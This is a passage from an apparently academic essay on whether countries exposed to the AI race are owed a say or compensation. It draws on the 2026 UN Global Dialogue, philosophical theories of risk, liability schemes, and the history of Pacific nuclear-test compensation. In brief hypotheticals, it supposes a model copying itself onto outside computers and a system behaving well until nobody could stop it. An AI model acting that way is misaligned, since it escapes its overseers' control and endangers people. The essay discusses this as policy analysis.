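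In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Its chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

This gives Kenya a public account of the danger that it would struggle to produce alone, but not a view inside the laboratories. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe complained that outsiders could see little of how companies manage risk internally beyond what the companies publish. Evidence is also of little use to a government that lacks people to assess it. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Urvashi Aneja, who founded a research studio in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of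 the least-discussed AI divides.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, counts more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. Every government had an equal seat in principle, but on CADE's count 30 UN members sent no delegation. Cost may be one reason, since G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) had asked in April for travel support so that developing countries could take part. ITU reported an objection from Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, that even well-meant discussions of AI governance are too concentrated in Geneva.

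At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. In context, he was demanding a voice for nations rather than the veto that the remark alone might suggest. He went on to say that many nations had had little say in decisions that might shape their futures, and he presented the UN as a place for them to set priorities. He also wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying them, according to a United Nations transcript of the session on safety.

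The meeting agreed on much less than that. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI offers great promise that countries must weigh against its risks; gaps in computing power and skills decide who benefits; AI must respect human rights, especially those of children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions severe risks such as catastrophe or loss of control, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's main themes and UN News had published *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) the day before the opening. EJIL: Talk! likewise found very little in the participants' statements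 about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace.

Developing countries mostly asked for things other than protection from dangerous AI training. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". It said that discussions of AI governance would be legitimate only if the Global South had an equal voice in them. Six of its seven requests concern matters such as control over national data, money for infrastructure, technology transfer and open-source AI. The seventh is for a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation. A country such as Kenya could use the seventh request to argue for limits on dangerous training, but the South Centre did not ask for such limits or for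 warning of dangerous training runs.

Governments more widely had the same priorities. Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Countries with a real say will sometimes use it to talk about electricity and jobs rather than extinction. The submissions also show that a government does not always voice its people's fears, which is a reason to include other groups in the discussions.

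The United States took part only at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. China sent its Geneva ambassador, who spoke about the gap between rich and poor countries (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai creating a World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China. Participants in the same private meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought it was more show than commitment. The two racing states did not raise their rivalry at either forum and left it for their September talks with each other.

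### Whether a say without power changes anything

A sceptic could accept every argument for giving exposed states a say and still think the Geneva meeting pointless. The Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges, and its main effect will probably be to help other countries make their rules compatible. The domination argument partly supports the sceptic, because a master who holds a weekly meeting to hear complaints still dominates the people who make them.

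Such a meeting could even make things worse. Erman and Furendal distinguish *normative* legitimacy, whether an institution has the right to decide, from *sociological* legitimacy, whether people believe it does. A racing state that attends a large UN conference, listens and changes nothing might gain sociological legitimacy without gaining any normative legitimacy.

A limited say can help a country even if it has no power over the decision. If Kenya had a month's warning before the release of a model that was unusually good at attacking computer networks, it could protect its hospitals and fewer patients might die, even though it could not delay the release. Written answers to objections could also help, because American voters and allied governments could read them and raise the same objections. The non-nuclear states won the disarmament article in the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having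 a veto over the treaty, although the article has proved weak.

A power to delay would go further but stop short of a veto. Britain's House of Lords cannot block most bills, but it can hold them up for about a year, which gives ministers a reason to compromise. Neither of the two racing states has offered a similar power, but a treaty could let two-thirds of its members postpone a training run for three months while independent experts examined it. The racing states would keep the final decision, but they would risk a delay if they ignored everyone else.

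### Whether wide participation is too slow

Nearly 200 governments take a long time to agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of the UN process, because including everyone makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, ten months after the first. The panel's report estimates that the amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it will multiply by about 2.7 to 5.7 between the two meetings.

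The next meeting should produce something more definite. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These will feed into a wider UN review in September 2027. But the General Assembly has authorised no further Dialogue after the New York meeting, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. Companies might reasonably refuse to wait for such a body to approve each model.

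Exposed states could have a say without all 193 governments deciding every case. A large assembly can set general limits in advance and leave individual cases to a smaller body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has about 180 members and a board of 35 that meets several times a year. An AI board of that size could include countries from every region, keep secrets better than 193 governments could, and meet at short notice.

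Emergencies would still need an exception. If a laboratory found that a model was copying itself onto outside computers, the staff should be able to shut it down without waiting for a board meeting and explain themselves afterwards. But companies plan the largest training runs, and the data centres they need, many months ahead, which leaves time to tell the Kenyan government before a run starts.

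## The case that exposed states are owed compensation

A claim to redress concerns who pays if a training run goes badly. Telling the Kenyan government about the run would not settle that. Owing compensation would constrain the racing states less than a veto or a vote would, because they could still make every decision as long as they paid. But nobody could collect compensation after the worst outcome of the AI race, which is human extinction.

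### Paying for the danger or for the damage

A racing state could pay everyone it endangers in advance, or it could pay only the people who are harmed. Endörfer illustrates the difference with Jeb, the farmer under the flight path. Suppose a falling aircraft part takes off Jeb's arm, and $500,000 would make up for the loss. One scheme pays $500,000 to each person hit. The other pays 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people under the flight paths, which is $500,000 multiplied by their one-in-a-million risk, and gives the injured nothing more. Either scheme costs about $5 million, and a risk-neutral farmer has no reason beforehand to prefer one to the other. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, he should prefer that scheme. After the accident, the airlines could then tell Jeb that they had already compensated him.

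Endörfer finds this callous and counts it against ex ante contractualism, which judges a risk by people's prospects beforehand. Its defenders can reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man anyway. But if that duty is worth $500,000 to Jeb, the rival ex post view would also permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main attraction, that it forbids less. If the duty covers only the drive to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. Most people dislike gambling, but a large enough advance payment would overcome that dislike.

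A state racing to build advanced AI might give every Kenyan free use of a medical chatbot and call it compensation for the danger. But a family whose daughter died when an AI-assisted attack shut down her hospital would reasonably think it was still owed compensation.

There is nevertheless a case for paying people in advance. Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, proposes that polluters pay a levy before anyone falls ill. People who live with pollution have worse prospects from the start because they are more likely to become ill and their homes may lose value. The levy would go towards improving those prospects. It would also spare sick people having to prove which factory caused their illness. Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, argues that being at risk makes people less free even if no damage follows.

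Like Perry, Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* against treating the risk itself as a harm, even when a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the driver. If Rowe is right, a state that exposed Kenyans to a catastrophe that never came might owe them an apology and a change of conduct rather than compensation.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick lists three rules that a society might apply to a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the people harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone at risk does. He thought people could turn either kind of compensation into the other. If everyone at risk were paid, they could pool the money and give it to those who were harmed. If only those harmed were paid, a person whose estate would receive money if he were killed could sell that right while alive, and so enjoy some of the money himself.

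Pooling works for Jeb's neighbours because ten million payments of 50 cents add up to $5 million, enough to compensate the expected ten or so victims. It fails for a global catastrophe. If there were a 1% chance of everyone dying in a single event, and each person received 1% of the value of a life, the pool would hold only a hundredth of the compensation due if the event happened.

### Whether money can buy permission

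Some payments repair a wrong, while others buy permission to do something. Hayenhjelm illustrates the difference with two examples in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*. Members of the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society, were notorious for wrecking restaurants and paying generously for the damage. A child who has broken an antique gramophone offers its owner an entire seashell collection. The shells don't cover the loss as the club's money does, but the child, unlike the club's members, shows regret and a wish never to have done it. Hayenhjelm thinks a payment that conveys both can right a wrong, even when the loss can't be repaired.

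A state that intends to keep racing can't make a payment of that sort in advance. It could promise Kenya money for any future harm, but that would resemble the Bullingdon Club's practice of wrecking restaurants and paying for the damage. Hayenhjelm concludes that such an offer may tempt people to accept a risk, but cannot justify imposing it on people who haven't accepted it. She gives compensation a smaller role. Where everyone has agreed to nuclear power, for example, it can make up for the extra danger to those who live beside the reactor. Kenya has not agreed to the AI race, so its government would first need an offer it was free to refuse.

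Nozick is the obvious authority for allowing risky acts if the people exposed are paid, but his conditions are stricter than a state in an AI race would want. He defines *full compensation* as enough to leave a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. This can still be unfair. If a Kenyan would have accepted as little as $1,000 for an act that earns an American $50,000, full compensation lets the American keep the other $49,000. *Market compensation*, the price they would have agreed on beforehand, would usually give the Kenyan more, and Nozick thought the best way to discover that price was to negotiate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that agreeing on terms in advance is better than imposing payment wherever bargaining is feasible.

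Nozick also excluded acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated. Someone might envy a neighbour who received $2,000 for a broken arm, yet spend an anxious month if a stranger said he might break her arm and pay her the same. For acts that people don't fear, Nozick would consider payment without prior consent only where asking is impossible or very costly. A racing state could reply that the hold-out problem makes bargaining with more than 190 governments very costly. But Nozick does not accept a victim's refusal as an excuse for acting without consent.

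### Losses that nobody can repair

If AI killed everyone, there would be no claimants, no court and no company to sue, so a promise to pay compensation afterwards is least useful for the most serious risk. The promise also does little to make developers careful. A company would lose everything it owns whether a lawsuit bankrupted it or its product ended civilisation, so fear of liability cannot make its owners work harder to prevent the end of civilisation than to prevent bankruptcy.

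Compensation cannot make up for even a single death. Endörfer's ex post contractualist would permit most risky activities if the victims received close to full compensation, which largely answers the worry that the view would ban all air travel. But activities that will foreseeably kill people need a different defence. Ambulances may run red lights because stopping would kill more patients than running the lights kills pedestrians. A defender of AI could make the same argument about cures for cancer, but it would support racing only if developing AI faster saved more lives than it took.

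Hayenhjelm looked for a stricter rule in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018). Her *reparability principle* comes in two versions:

- It is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle, because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing.
- It is wrong to impose a risk of harm that people could repair, though not compensate for, if the damage would exceed what they could realistically repair.

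The first version applies most clearly to loss of control. Extinction would end humanity as a kind, and if people survived but never governed themselves again, they would have lost something else that nobody could restore. If engineers regained control of a runaway system after a week, the first version would not apply, and the question would be how much damage the system had done by then.

A severe cyberattack falls mainly under the second version. Hospitals can replace computers and power companies can replace burnt-out transformers, but large transformers can take years to arrive. An attack that destroyed hundreds of them across several countries could therefore do more damage than manufacturers could repair in time. Neither version deals well with the patients who would die in such an attack. Each patient is irreplaceable, but the first version protects kinds rather than individuals,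 and the second assumes that repair is possible.

Economic disruption is the easiest of the three to put right. If AI took the jobs of Kenyan call-centre workers, money could replace their wages and pay for retraining. Neither version would therefore forbid the risk, and ordinary compensation would be the right remedy. That would change if the disruption brought down a government or left a generation without work.

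Neither version of the principle sets a minimum probability, which is an obvious gap. Taken literally, the first would forbid an experiment with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of causing extinction, a risk even Häggström would ignore. But Hayenhjelm designed the principle for decisions in which people do not know how likely the outcomes are or even which moral theory to trust. Estimates of AI risk range from near zero to near certainty, so a rule that does not need an agreed probability has some appeal.

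Sunstein (2018) takes a milder approach in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*. He thinks it often makes sense to give something up to keep things as they are and learn more before risking a loss that nobody can undo. With AI, that would mean accepting a delay and the loss of lives that Bostrom counts as its result.

### The price of the risk

If the race exposes each of the 6.5 billion people outside the two racing states to a 1% chance of death, the expected toll is 65 million deaths. At $1 million a life, the fair price of that exposure is $65 trillion, or $10,000 a person. If the chance of death is 0.1%, the price is $6.5 trillion, or $1,000 a person. The 0.1% risk corresponds to the median expert forecast for 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, which was a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

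Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year, according to figures Fortune reported in October 2026. The higher price is about 88 times that sum, and the lower one is almost nine times. A price would equal that spending only if the risk of death were about 1 in 8,800.

The price of the risk should be compared with what AI produces, not with what is spent on it, so this comparison does not prove that the race is a bad bargain. Nozick suggested judging pollution in a similar way, by whether the people who benefit from an activity would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it hurts. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If AI permanently raised it by 5%, the total gain would exceed $65 trillion within about eleven years, before discounting for the delay. On those assumptions, the gains could cover compensation for the risk,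 though nobody has offered to pay it. The calculation also leaves out the lives that AI might save, and it attributes to the race some danger that slower development would also create. If racing accounts for only a tenth of a 1% risk, the lower price is the right one.

The value of $1 million a life is also a choice. American regulators use more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and using their figure would multiply both prices by at least ten. Economists usually get lower values in poor countries, because people there have less money to spend on safety. A racing state that used those values would find it cheapest to endanger the poorest people. Hayenhjelm worries about this in any scheme that only has to leave victims no worse off, since very little compensation would make people who lack food and shelter better off. Setting a single price for everyone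 avoids this problem, and $10,000 would be several years' income for the average Kenyan. Some Kenyans might well accept that much, which is a reason to make them the offer instead of assuming they would agree.

The comparison does show that AI companies are not paying for the danger and could not pay for it out of their present budgets. Their projects look cheaper to investors than they are for the world, because other people bear one of the largest costs, the risk. And if that risk is anywhere near 1%, a company could not keep a promise to compensate everybody after a catastrophe.

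### Treaties, insurance and shared profits

Several compensation arrangements that governments have used for other dangerous technologies could be adapted to AI. They differ in who pays, when they pay, and how much the claimant has to prove.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space liability | The launching state | After damage | That its object caused the damage |
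| Nuclear liability | The plant's operator, usually up to a cap | After an accident | That the accident caused the damage |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through an insurer | Premiums before, claims after | That the model caused the damage and, under most present law, that someone was negligent |
| Profit sharing | The company | Once profits pass a threshold | Only how large the profits are |
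| A levy on risky work | The developer | Before the work starts | Only how much of the work it does |

The space treaty of 1972 is a rare case in which great powers promised to pay for harm caused by their own race. As ECOLEX's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* summarises it, launching states are absolutely liable for damage on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless, and must restore victims to the position they would otherwise have been in. The state pays even if a private company built the rocket, so a similar treaty for AI would make the United States liable for damage caused by OpenAI. The definition of damage, in the text published by Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal site, covers death, injury and lost property but not exposure to risk, so a state owes nothing for a satellite that passes safely overhead.

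States have used the treaty once, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The treaty provides for a commission to settle disputes, but the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Responsibility was also easier to prove than it would be for AI. The satellite was known to be Soviet, whereas an attacker might use a stolen or altered copy of a model and leave no sign of where it came from.

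Nuclear treaties put the whole liability on the plant's operator, who must pay without proof of fault and carry insurance. In return, many countries cap the operator's liability. The revised Paris Convention, which covers much of Western Europe, sets a minimum of €700 million, and countries may require more. Shared among 6.5 billion people, €700 million comes to about 11 cents each. *Hazardous Activities and Civil Strict Liability* finds that a cap creates a conflict between polluters and victims, because polluters with limited funds prefer one. Removing the cap helps victims only if somebody has the money to pay them. Japan does not cap its operators' liability, and since the Fukushima accident of 2011 the plant's owner has paid out more than ¥10 trillion, over eighty times the insurance the law required. It could do so only because the government supported it financially. Countries can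 also stay outside the treaties. The Soviet Union had done so before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and it paid its neighbours nothing. Even a fund set up for particular victims can run out, as the one behind the Marshall Islands' nuclear claims tribunal did.

Compulsory insurance addresses a problem Nozick left unsettled, whether people may take risks when they could not afford to compensate the victims. Allowing this exposes others to losses that may go uncompensated, but forbidding it restricts many people who would never have hurt anyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Weil proposes requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's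 notice for a talk he gave in February. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more. American victims must currently prove negligence, which Weil criticizes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he likens frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law makes people pay for harm however careful they were.

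No insurer could cover a global catastrophe. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion of capital, which would cover fewer than a million deaths at $1 million each. Weil proposes charging developers for the uninsurable danger when a smaller accident reaches court. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. For the developer to face that $100 million as an expected cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's own loss, each time the smaller accident happened.

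Judges may reject this idea. LawAI, a legal research institute that defends it, reports that courts have been reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the loss. The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. Weil concedes that liability will probably not deter enough if a danger comes without such warnings, and an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give none. A Kenyan victim would also have to sue in America or China, and American judges often tell foreign claimants to sue at home.

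Profit sharing could provide compensation without going through the courts. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose the threshold were 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion in a year and gave away half of the excess would pay $400 billion, or about $62 for each person outside the racing states. The payment would be worth having, but it would come only after the company had succeeded, so the people exposed would face the danger for years first. If a catastrophe came before then, or competition kept profits below the threshold, they would get nothing.

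A levy like the one Ferretti proposes for pollution would start immediately. If developers paid 5% of this year's $740 billion, it would raise $37 billion, and Kenya's share by population would be about $325 million. Like the UN's loss and damage fund for climate change, it could pay out without establishing who caused which harm. The Kenyan government could spend the money on laboratories that detect new viruses and on backup systems for hospitals, which would prevent some of the deaths that no later payment could compensate for. The levy would still be far below the calculated price of the risk, and by Endörfer's reasoning it should not cancel the claims of anyone harmed later.

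## What the Pacific nuclear tests show about paying for exposure

The United States has already tried to compensate people it endangered while racing a rival. Between 1946 and 1958 it exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, a chain of low coral atolls between Hawaii and Australia. From 1947 it governed the islands under a United Nations trusteeship that required it to protect the inhabitants' health. The UN human rights office's *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024) puts the combined force of the explosions at about 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

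### How the navy obtained Bikini

On 10 February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt of the US Navy met the people of Bikini Atoll after church and asked them to leave their homes "for the welfare of all men". The Bikinians were grateful to the Americans, who had ended a brutal Japanese occupation two years earlier, and felt unable to refuse. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025), a study funded by Greenpeace Germany, points out that Washington had already chosen Bikini in January. A refusal would probably not have changed that decision.

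The Bikinians thought they were leaving for a short time. In March the Americans moved 167 of them to Rongerik, a much smaller atoll, where they were starving within months. By the end of 1948 they were on Kili, an island less than half the size of Bikini, with no lagoon to fish in. In 1968 the United States announced that Bikini was habitable again, and some went back. Scientists then found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and in 1978 the Americans moved them out again. The people of Enewetak, the site of 44 of the tests, expected to be away for three to five years but waited more than thirty.

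The American military had reason to doubt that the Marshall Islands were a suitable site. After the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, its chief of radiological safety advised against repeating a test of that size within 240 kilometres of people. Rongelap Atoll is about 180 kilometres from Bikini. By April 1948, after three tests in the islands, the military had concluded that most of the Marshalls had unsuitable weather for atomic testing. It kept testing there anyway, and some of the later bombs were hundreds of times more powerful than the first.

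### Bravo and the petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, its largest hydrogen bomb, at Bikini. Fallout drifted over several inhabited atolls, and children played in it because it looked like snow. The Americans took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap and two other atolls. They never evacuated a fourth, Ailuk, although they knew people there would receive more radiation than the permitted limit. An official assessment held that the effort seemed too great compared with the possible health risk.

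US officials have called the exposure an accident, caused by an unexpectedly large explosion and a sudden change of wind. But OHCHR cites a history published by a US defence agency, which states that the size of the explosion "was not a total surprise" and that the wind shift made no significant difference to the fallout on Rongelap. *Uncompensated Harm* (Pollen, Kanhoush and colleagues, 2026) adds that officials had at least six hours' notice that the wind would carry fallout towards inhabited atolls. The report compares American and French compensation for nuclear testing. Students at the Geneva Graduate Institute wrote it with guidance from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), whose views it does not necessarily reflect.

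On 6 May 1954 the Marshallese sent an "urgent plea" to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories. They asked for the tests to stop immediately or, if they were absolutely necessary, for every possible precaution. The Americans exploded another bomb the following week. In July the US representative told the Council that no other place under American jurisdiction would have been less dangerous, and that everyone exposed to radiation had recovered. The Council accepted this and recommended that if the United States "considers it necessary" to hold more tests, it should make sure that nobody was endangered again.

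The Marshallese had therefore received a hearing and a reasoned answer, which is more than most countries have received about the AI race, but it did them little good. The Council, which included the United States, let the Americans decide whether the tests were necessary and relied on American statements about the islanders' health. When the Marshallese petitioned again in 1956, the Council reaffirmed its earlier resolution, and the United States then held another 49 tests in the islands.

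The exposed people of Rongelap later suffered unusually high rates of thyroid cancer. In 1957 the United States declared their atoll "perfectly safe" and sent them home, while noting that their return would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". They left again in 1985, at their own request, because they feared the remaining radioactivity. In 1995 a US government advisory committee found that researchers had apparently neither sought nor obtained the islanders' consent for tests and treatment. It recommended an apology. The US government apologised to the American subjects of its radiation experiments, but not to the Marshallese.

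### A settlement and an empty fund

The Marshall Islands declared independence in 1979. According to a report to the UN Human Rights Council on displacement, the United States recognised it only in 1986, when a treaty between them, the Compact of Free Association, took effect. In the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for damage caused by its nuclear tests. A linked agreement, the 177 Agreement, settled "all claims, past, present and future" and barred the Marshallese from suing the United States.

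In exchange, the United States put $150 million into a trust fund. The Marshallese set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide who should receive compensation. A claimant had to show that they had lived in the islands during the testing years and had one of 36 listed diseases. The tribunal then presumed that radiation had caused the disease. It also put a value on damaged and lost land.

The tribunal's awards came to more than $2.3 billion, over fifteen times the original fund. The tribunal could pay claimants only part of what it had awarded them. The fund ran out in 2009, and no claimant has received the full amount. Pollen and colleagues report that $2.2 billion in property awards and about $23 million in illness awards remain unpaid. The people who lost their atolls were therefore compensated much less fully than those who fell ill.

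Several Marshallese groups sued for the rest in American courts, which dismissed the cases because of the 177 Agreement, most recently in 2009. The Marshallese government also petitioned Congress for more money in 2000, citing newly declassified documents. It used a clause that allowed such a request if it discovered damage that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". The clause did not oblige Congress to pay, even if a petition met every condition. The US State Department reported in 2004 that the petition did not meet the conditions, and Congress has not acted on it.

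The US government regards the matter as closed, and it has some grounds for doing so. It accepted responsibility in writing, which few nuclear powers have done, and Marshallese voters approved the Compact in a plebiscite. It says it has provided an estimated $850 million to the affected communities, including payments made before 1986. According to Just Security's *A Human Rights Approach to Nuclear Regimes*, the US delegation to the Human Rights Council in October 2024 cited more than $600 million for claims, resettlement, clean-up and health care, and questioned the scientific and historical evidence in OHCHR's report. But some of the payments were labelled *ex gratia*, meaning that the payer does not admit to owing them, so they lack the acknowledgement that Hayenhjelm thinks can make money a form of repair.

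OHCHR replies that the settlement does not necessarily rule out further remedies. The Marshall Islands was under American authority when it agreed to the terms, and the United States had information the Marshallese could not fully see. OHCHR cites the International Court of Justice's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, which Britain separated from its colony of Mauritius with the agreement of the colony's ministers. The court doubted that an agreement can be called international when one party is under the other's authority. The comparison is imperfect because the Marshallese held a vote, but voters who had not seen the classified records could not know how much they were giving up.

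New agreements took effect in May 2024 and provide economic aid until 2043. Pollen and colleagues describe a $700 million fund in them as a possible source of money for the unpaid awards. But OHCHR finds that the agreements leave the 177 Agreement unchanged and are not presented as reparations, and that the United States may attach any conditions to the grants.

### The UN's second look

In 2022 the Human Rights Council asked OHCHR to study what the tests had done to the Marshallese. OHCHR's report recommended that the United States consider a formal apology, release its records and consider funding full reparation. When OHCHR's staff consulted the Marshallese, missing information was the issue raised most often, according to UN Geneva (2024). The United States says it has declassified more than 10 million pages, some heavily redacted. A study for the US government estimated that at least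 40 million more pages still needed processing, and that declassifying further documents on the 67 tests would cost $100–200 million. The 2024 agreements include $10 million to make documents that the Marshallese already have easier to use.

OHCHR's second report, presented on 1 October 2026, found that the settlement had left out harm to future generations, moral damage and environmental damage, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). Leaving out future generations is a large omission because some of the plutonium in the islands has a half-life of 24,000 years. The report also suggested that the international community, through the Trusteeship Council, consider acknowledging and apologising for what the tests did to people's rights. The Marshallese president, Hilda Heine, had called for a UN apology a few days earlier,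 as PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026) reports. At the debate, her country's delegation asked how there could be justice when those responsible insisted that the matter was settled. The United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council in 2025 and did not take part.

An apology from the UN would acknowledge a wrong separate from that of the United States, which carried out the tests. The Trusteeship Council had a duty to supervise the United States, but it allowed the tests to continue, relying on assurances it had not verified. An international body that approved dangerous AI training without verifying the developer's assurances could bear similar responsibility.

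### France's rules of proof

France conducted 193 nuclear tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, after 17 in the Algerian Sahara. Its compensation scheme, the Morin Law of 2010, shows that whether claimants are paid depends heavily on what each side has to prove.

Under the original law, a claimant had to have been in an affected area at the relevant time and have one of 18 listed cancers. The authorities were then supposed to presume that the tests had caused the cancer, unless they considered the risk from the tests "negligible". The minister of defence made the final decision. In practice, the "negligible" exception was applied so widely that the presumption rarely helped claimants, and by 2013 the state had rejected 98.7% of claims. Parliament then extended the eligible area to all of French Polynesia, added three cancers and made the compensation committee independent of the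 defence ministry. But by the end of 2017, after seven years, the scheme had still accepted only 31 claims and rejected 97.5%.

In 2017 Parliament removed the "negligible risk" exception. France's highest administrative court soon advised that the state could still refuse a claim if it proved that the disease was due entirely to another cause. In 2018 the committee adopted a new test, which later became law, requiring that the claimant had received at least one millisievert of radiation in a year, less than half of what people typically get from natural sources. By December 2024 France had recognised 1,026 victims, nearly a thousand of them since 2017, and had awarded €90.8 million. The new rules don't account for all of the increase in accepted claims, because a team began helping Polynesians file claims in 2022.

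Having a threshold is reasonable because many Polynesians would have developed cancer without the nuclear tests, and a very small dose is unlikely to be the cause. But nobody can now measure how much radiation a person received in 1974, so the committee depends on estimates, most of them based on French military measurements. Pollen and colleagues report that the margin of error is sometimes larger than the dose itself. In 2024 the committee rejected 243 people who met every other condition because their estimated dose was too low.

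Algerians have done far worse under the same law, with only two successful claims. Many of those exposed were nomads who could not prove where they had lived, and Algerians who worked at the test sites often had no written contract. France did not translate the law into Algerian Arabic until 2023.

The United States has a third scheme for its own citizens, the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which covers civilians who lived downwind of the tests in Nevada and New Mexico, among others. It excludes the Marshallese, although the bombs tested in their islands together had over a hundred times the explosive force of all the atmospheric tests in Nevada.

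| Scheme | What a claimant must show | Who decides | Limit on the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands tribunal | Residence during the tests and one of 36 diseases | A Marshallese tribunal | A $150 million fund | Over $2.3 billion awarded, mostly unpaid |
| France's Morin Law | Presence, one of 23 diseases and an estimated dose above the threshold | A French committee | About €10 million a year | €90.8 million awarded to 1,026 people by the end of 2024 |
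| US scheme for downwind civilians | Presence in a listed area and one of 19 diseases | The US Justice Department | $100,000 a person, with no cap on the total | Over $1.4 billion awarded by March 2026 |

Pollen and colleagues note that the Marshallese tribunal, the only one of the three that the testing state did not run, recognised the most diseases. They infer that governments draw up lists of recognised diseases partly to serve their own interests. That is plausible, but a tribunal that awards somebody else's money also has a reason to be generous, so the longest list isn't necessarily the most accurate.

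### Kiribati and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

The people of Kiribati, another Pacific island country, have received even less. Britain held nine tests there in 1957 and 1958, when the islands were a British colony, and the United States held another 24 in 1962. Neither country has set up a scheme for the islanders like the one in the Marshalls. Pollen and colleagues quote a British report from the period which acknowledged that looser radiation limits would pose a health risk, but "only to primitive peoples".

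Kiribati has since pressed for help through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. Article 6 requires each member to give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed, and to help them take part in social and economic life. Members must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Victims do not have to show who was to blame, so a sick person on Christmas Island can ask her own government for treatment without first getting Britain to accept responsibility.

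The drawback is that Article 6 gives the first duty to the country that suffered the harm. To correct this, Article 7 requires every member that is able to help to assist the affected members, and it gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a particular responsibility to do so. But no country that has tested nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so that last duty currently binds nobody. Victims cannot enforce the treaty either, because only states can use its dispute procedure. ICAN's *At the UN* (2026) reports that Kiribati and the Marshall Islands were still arguing for action at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, while governments prepared for the treaty's first review conference.

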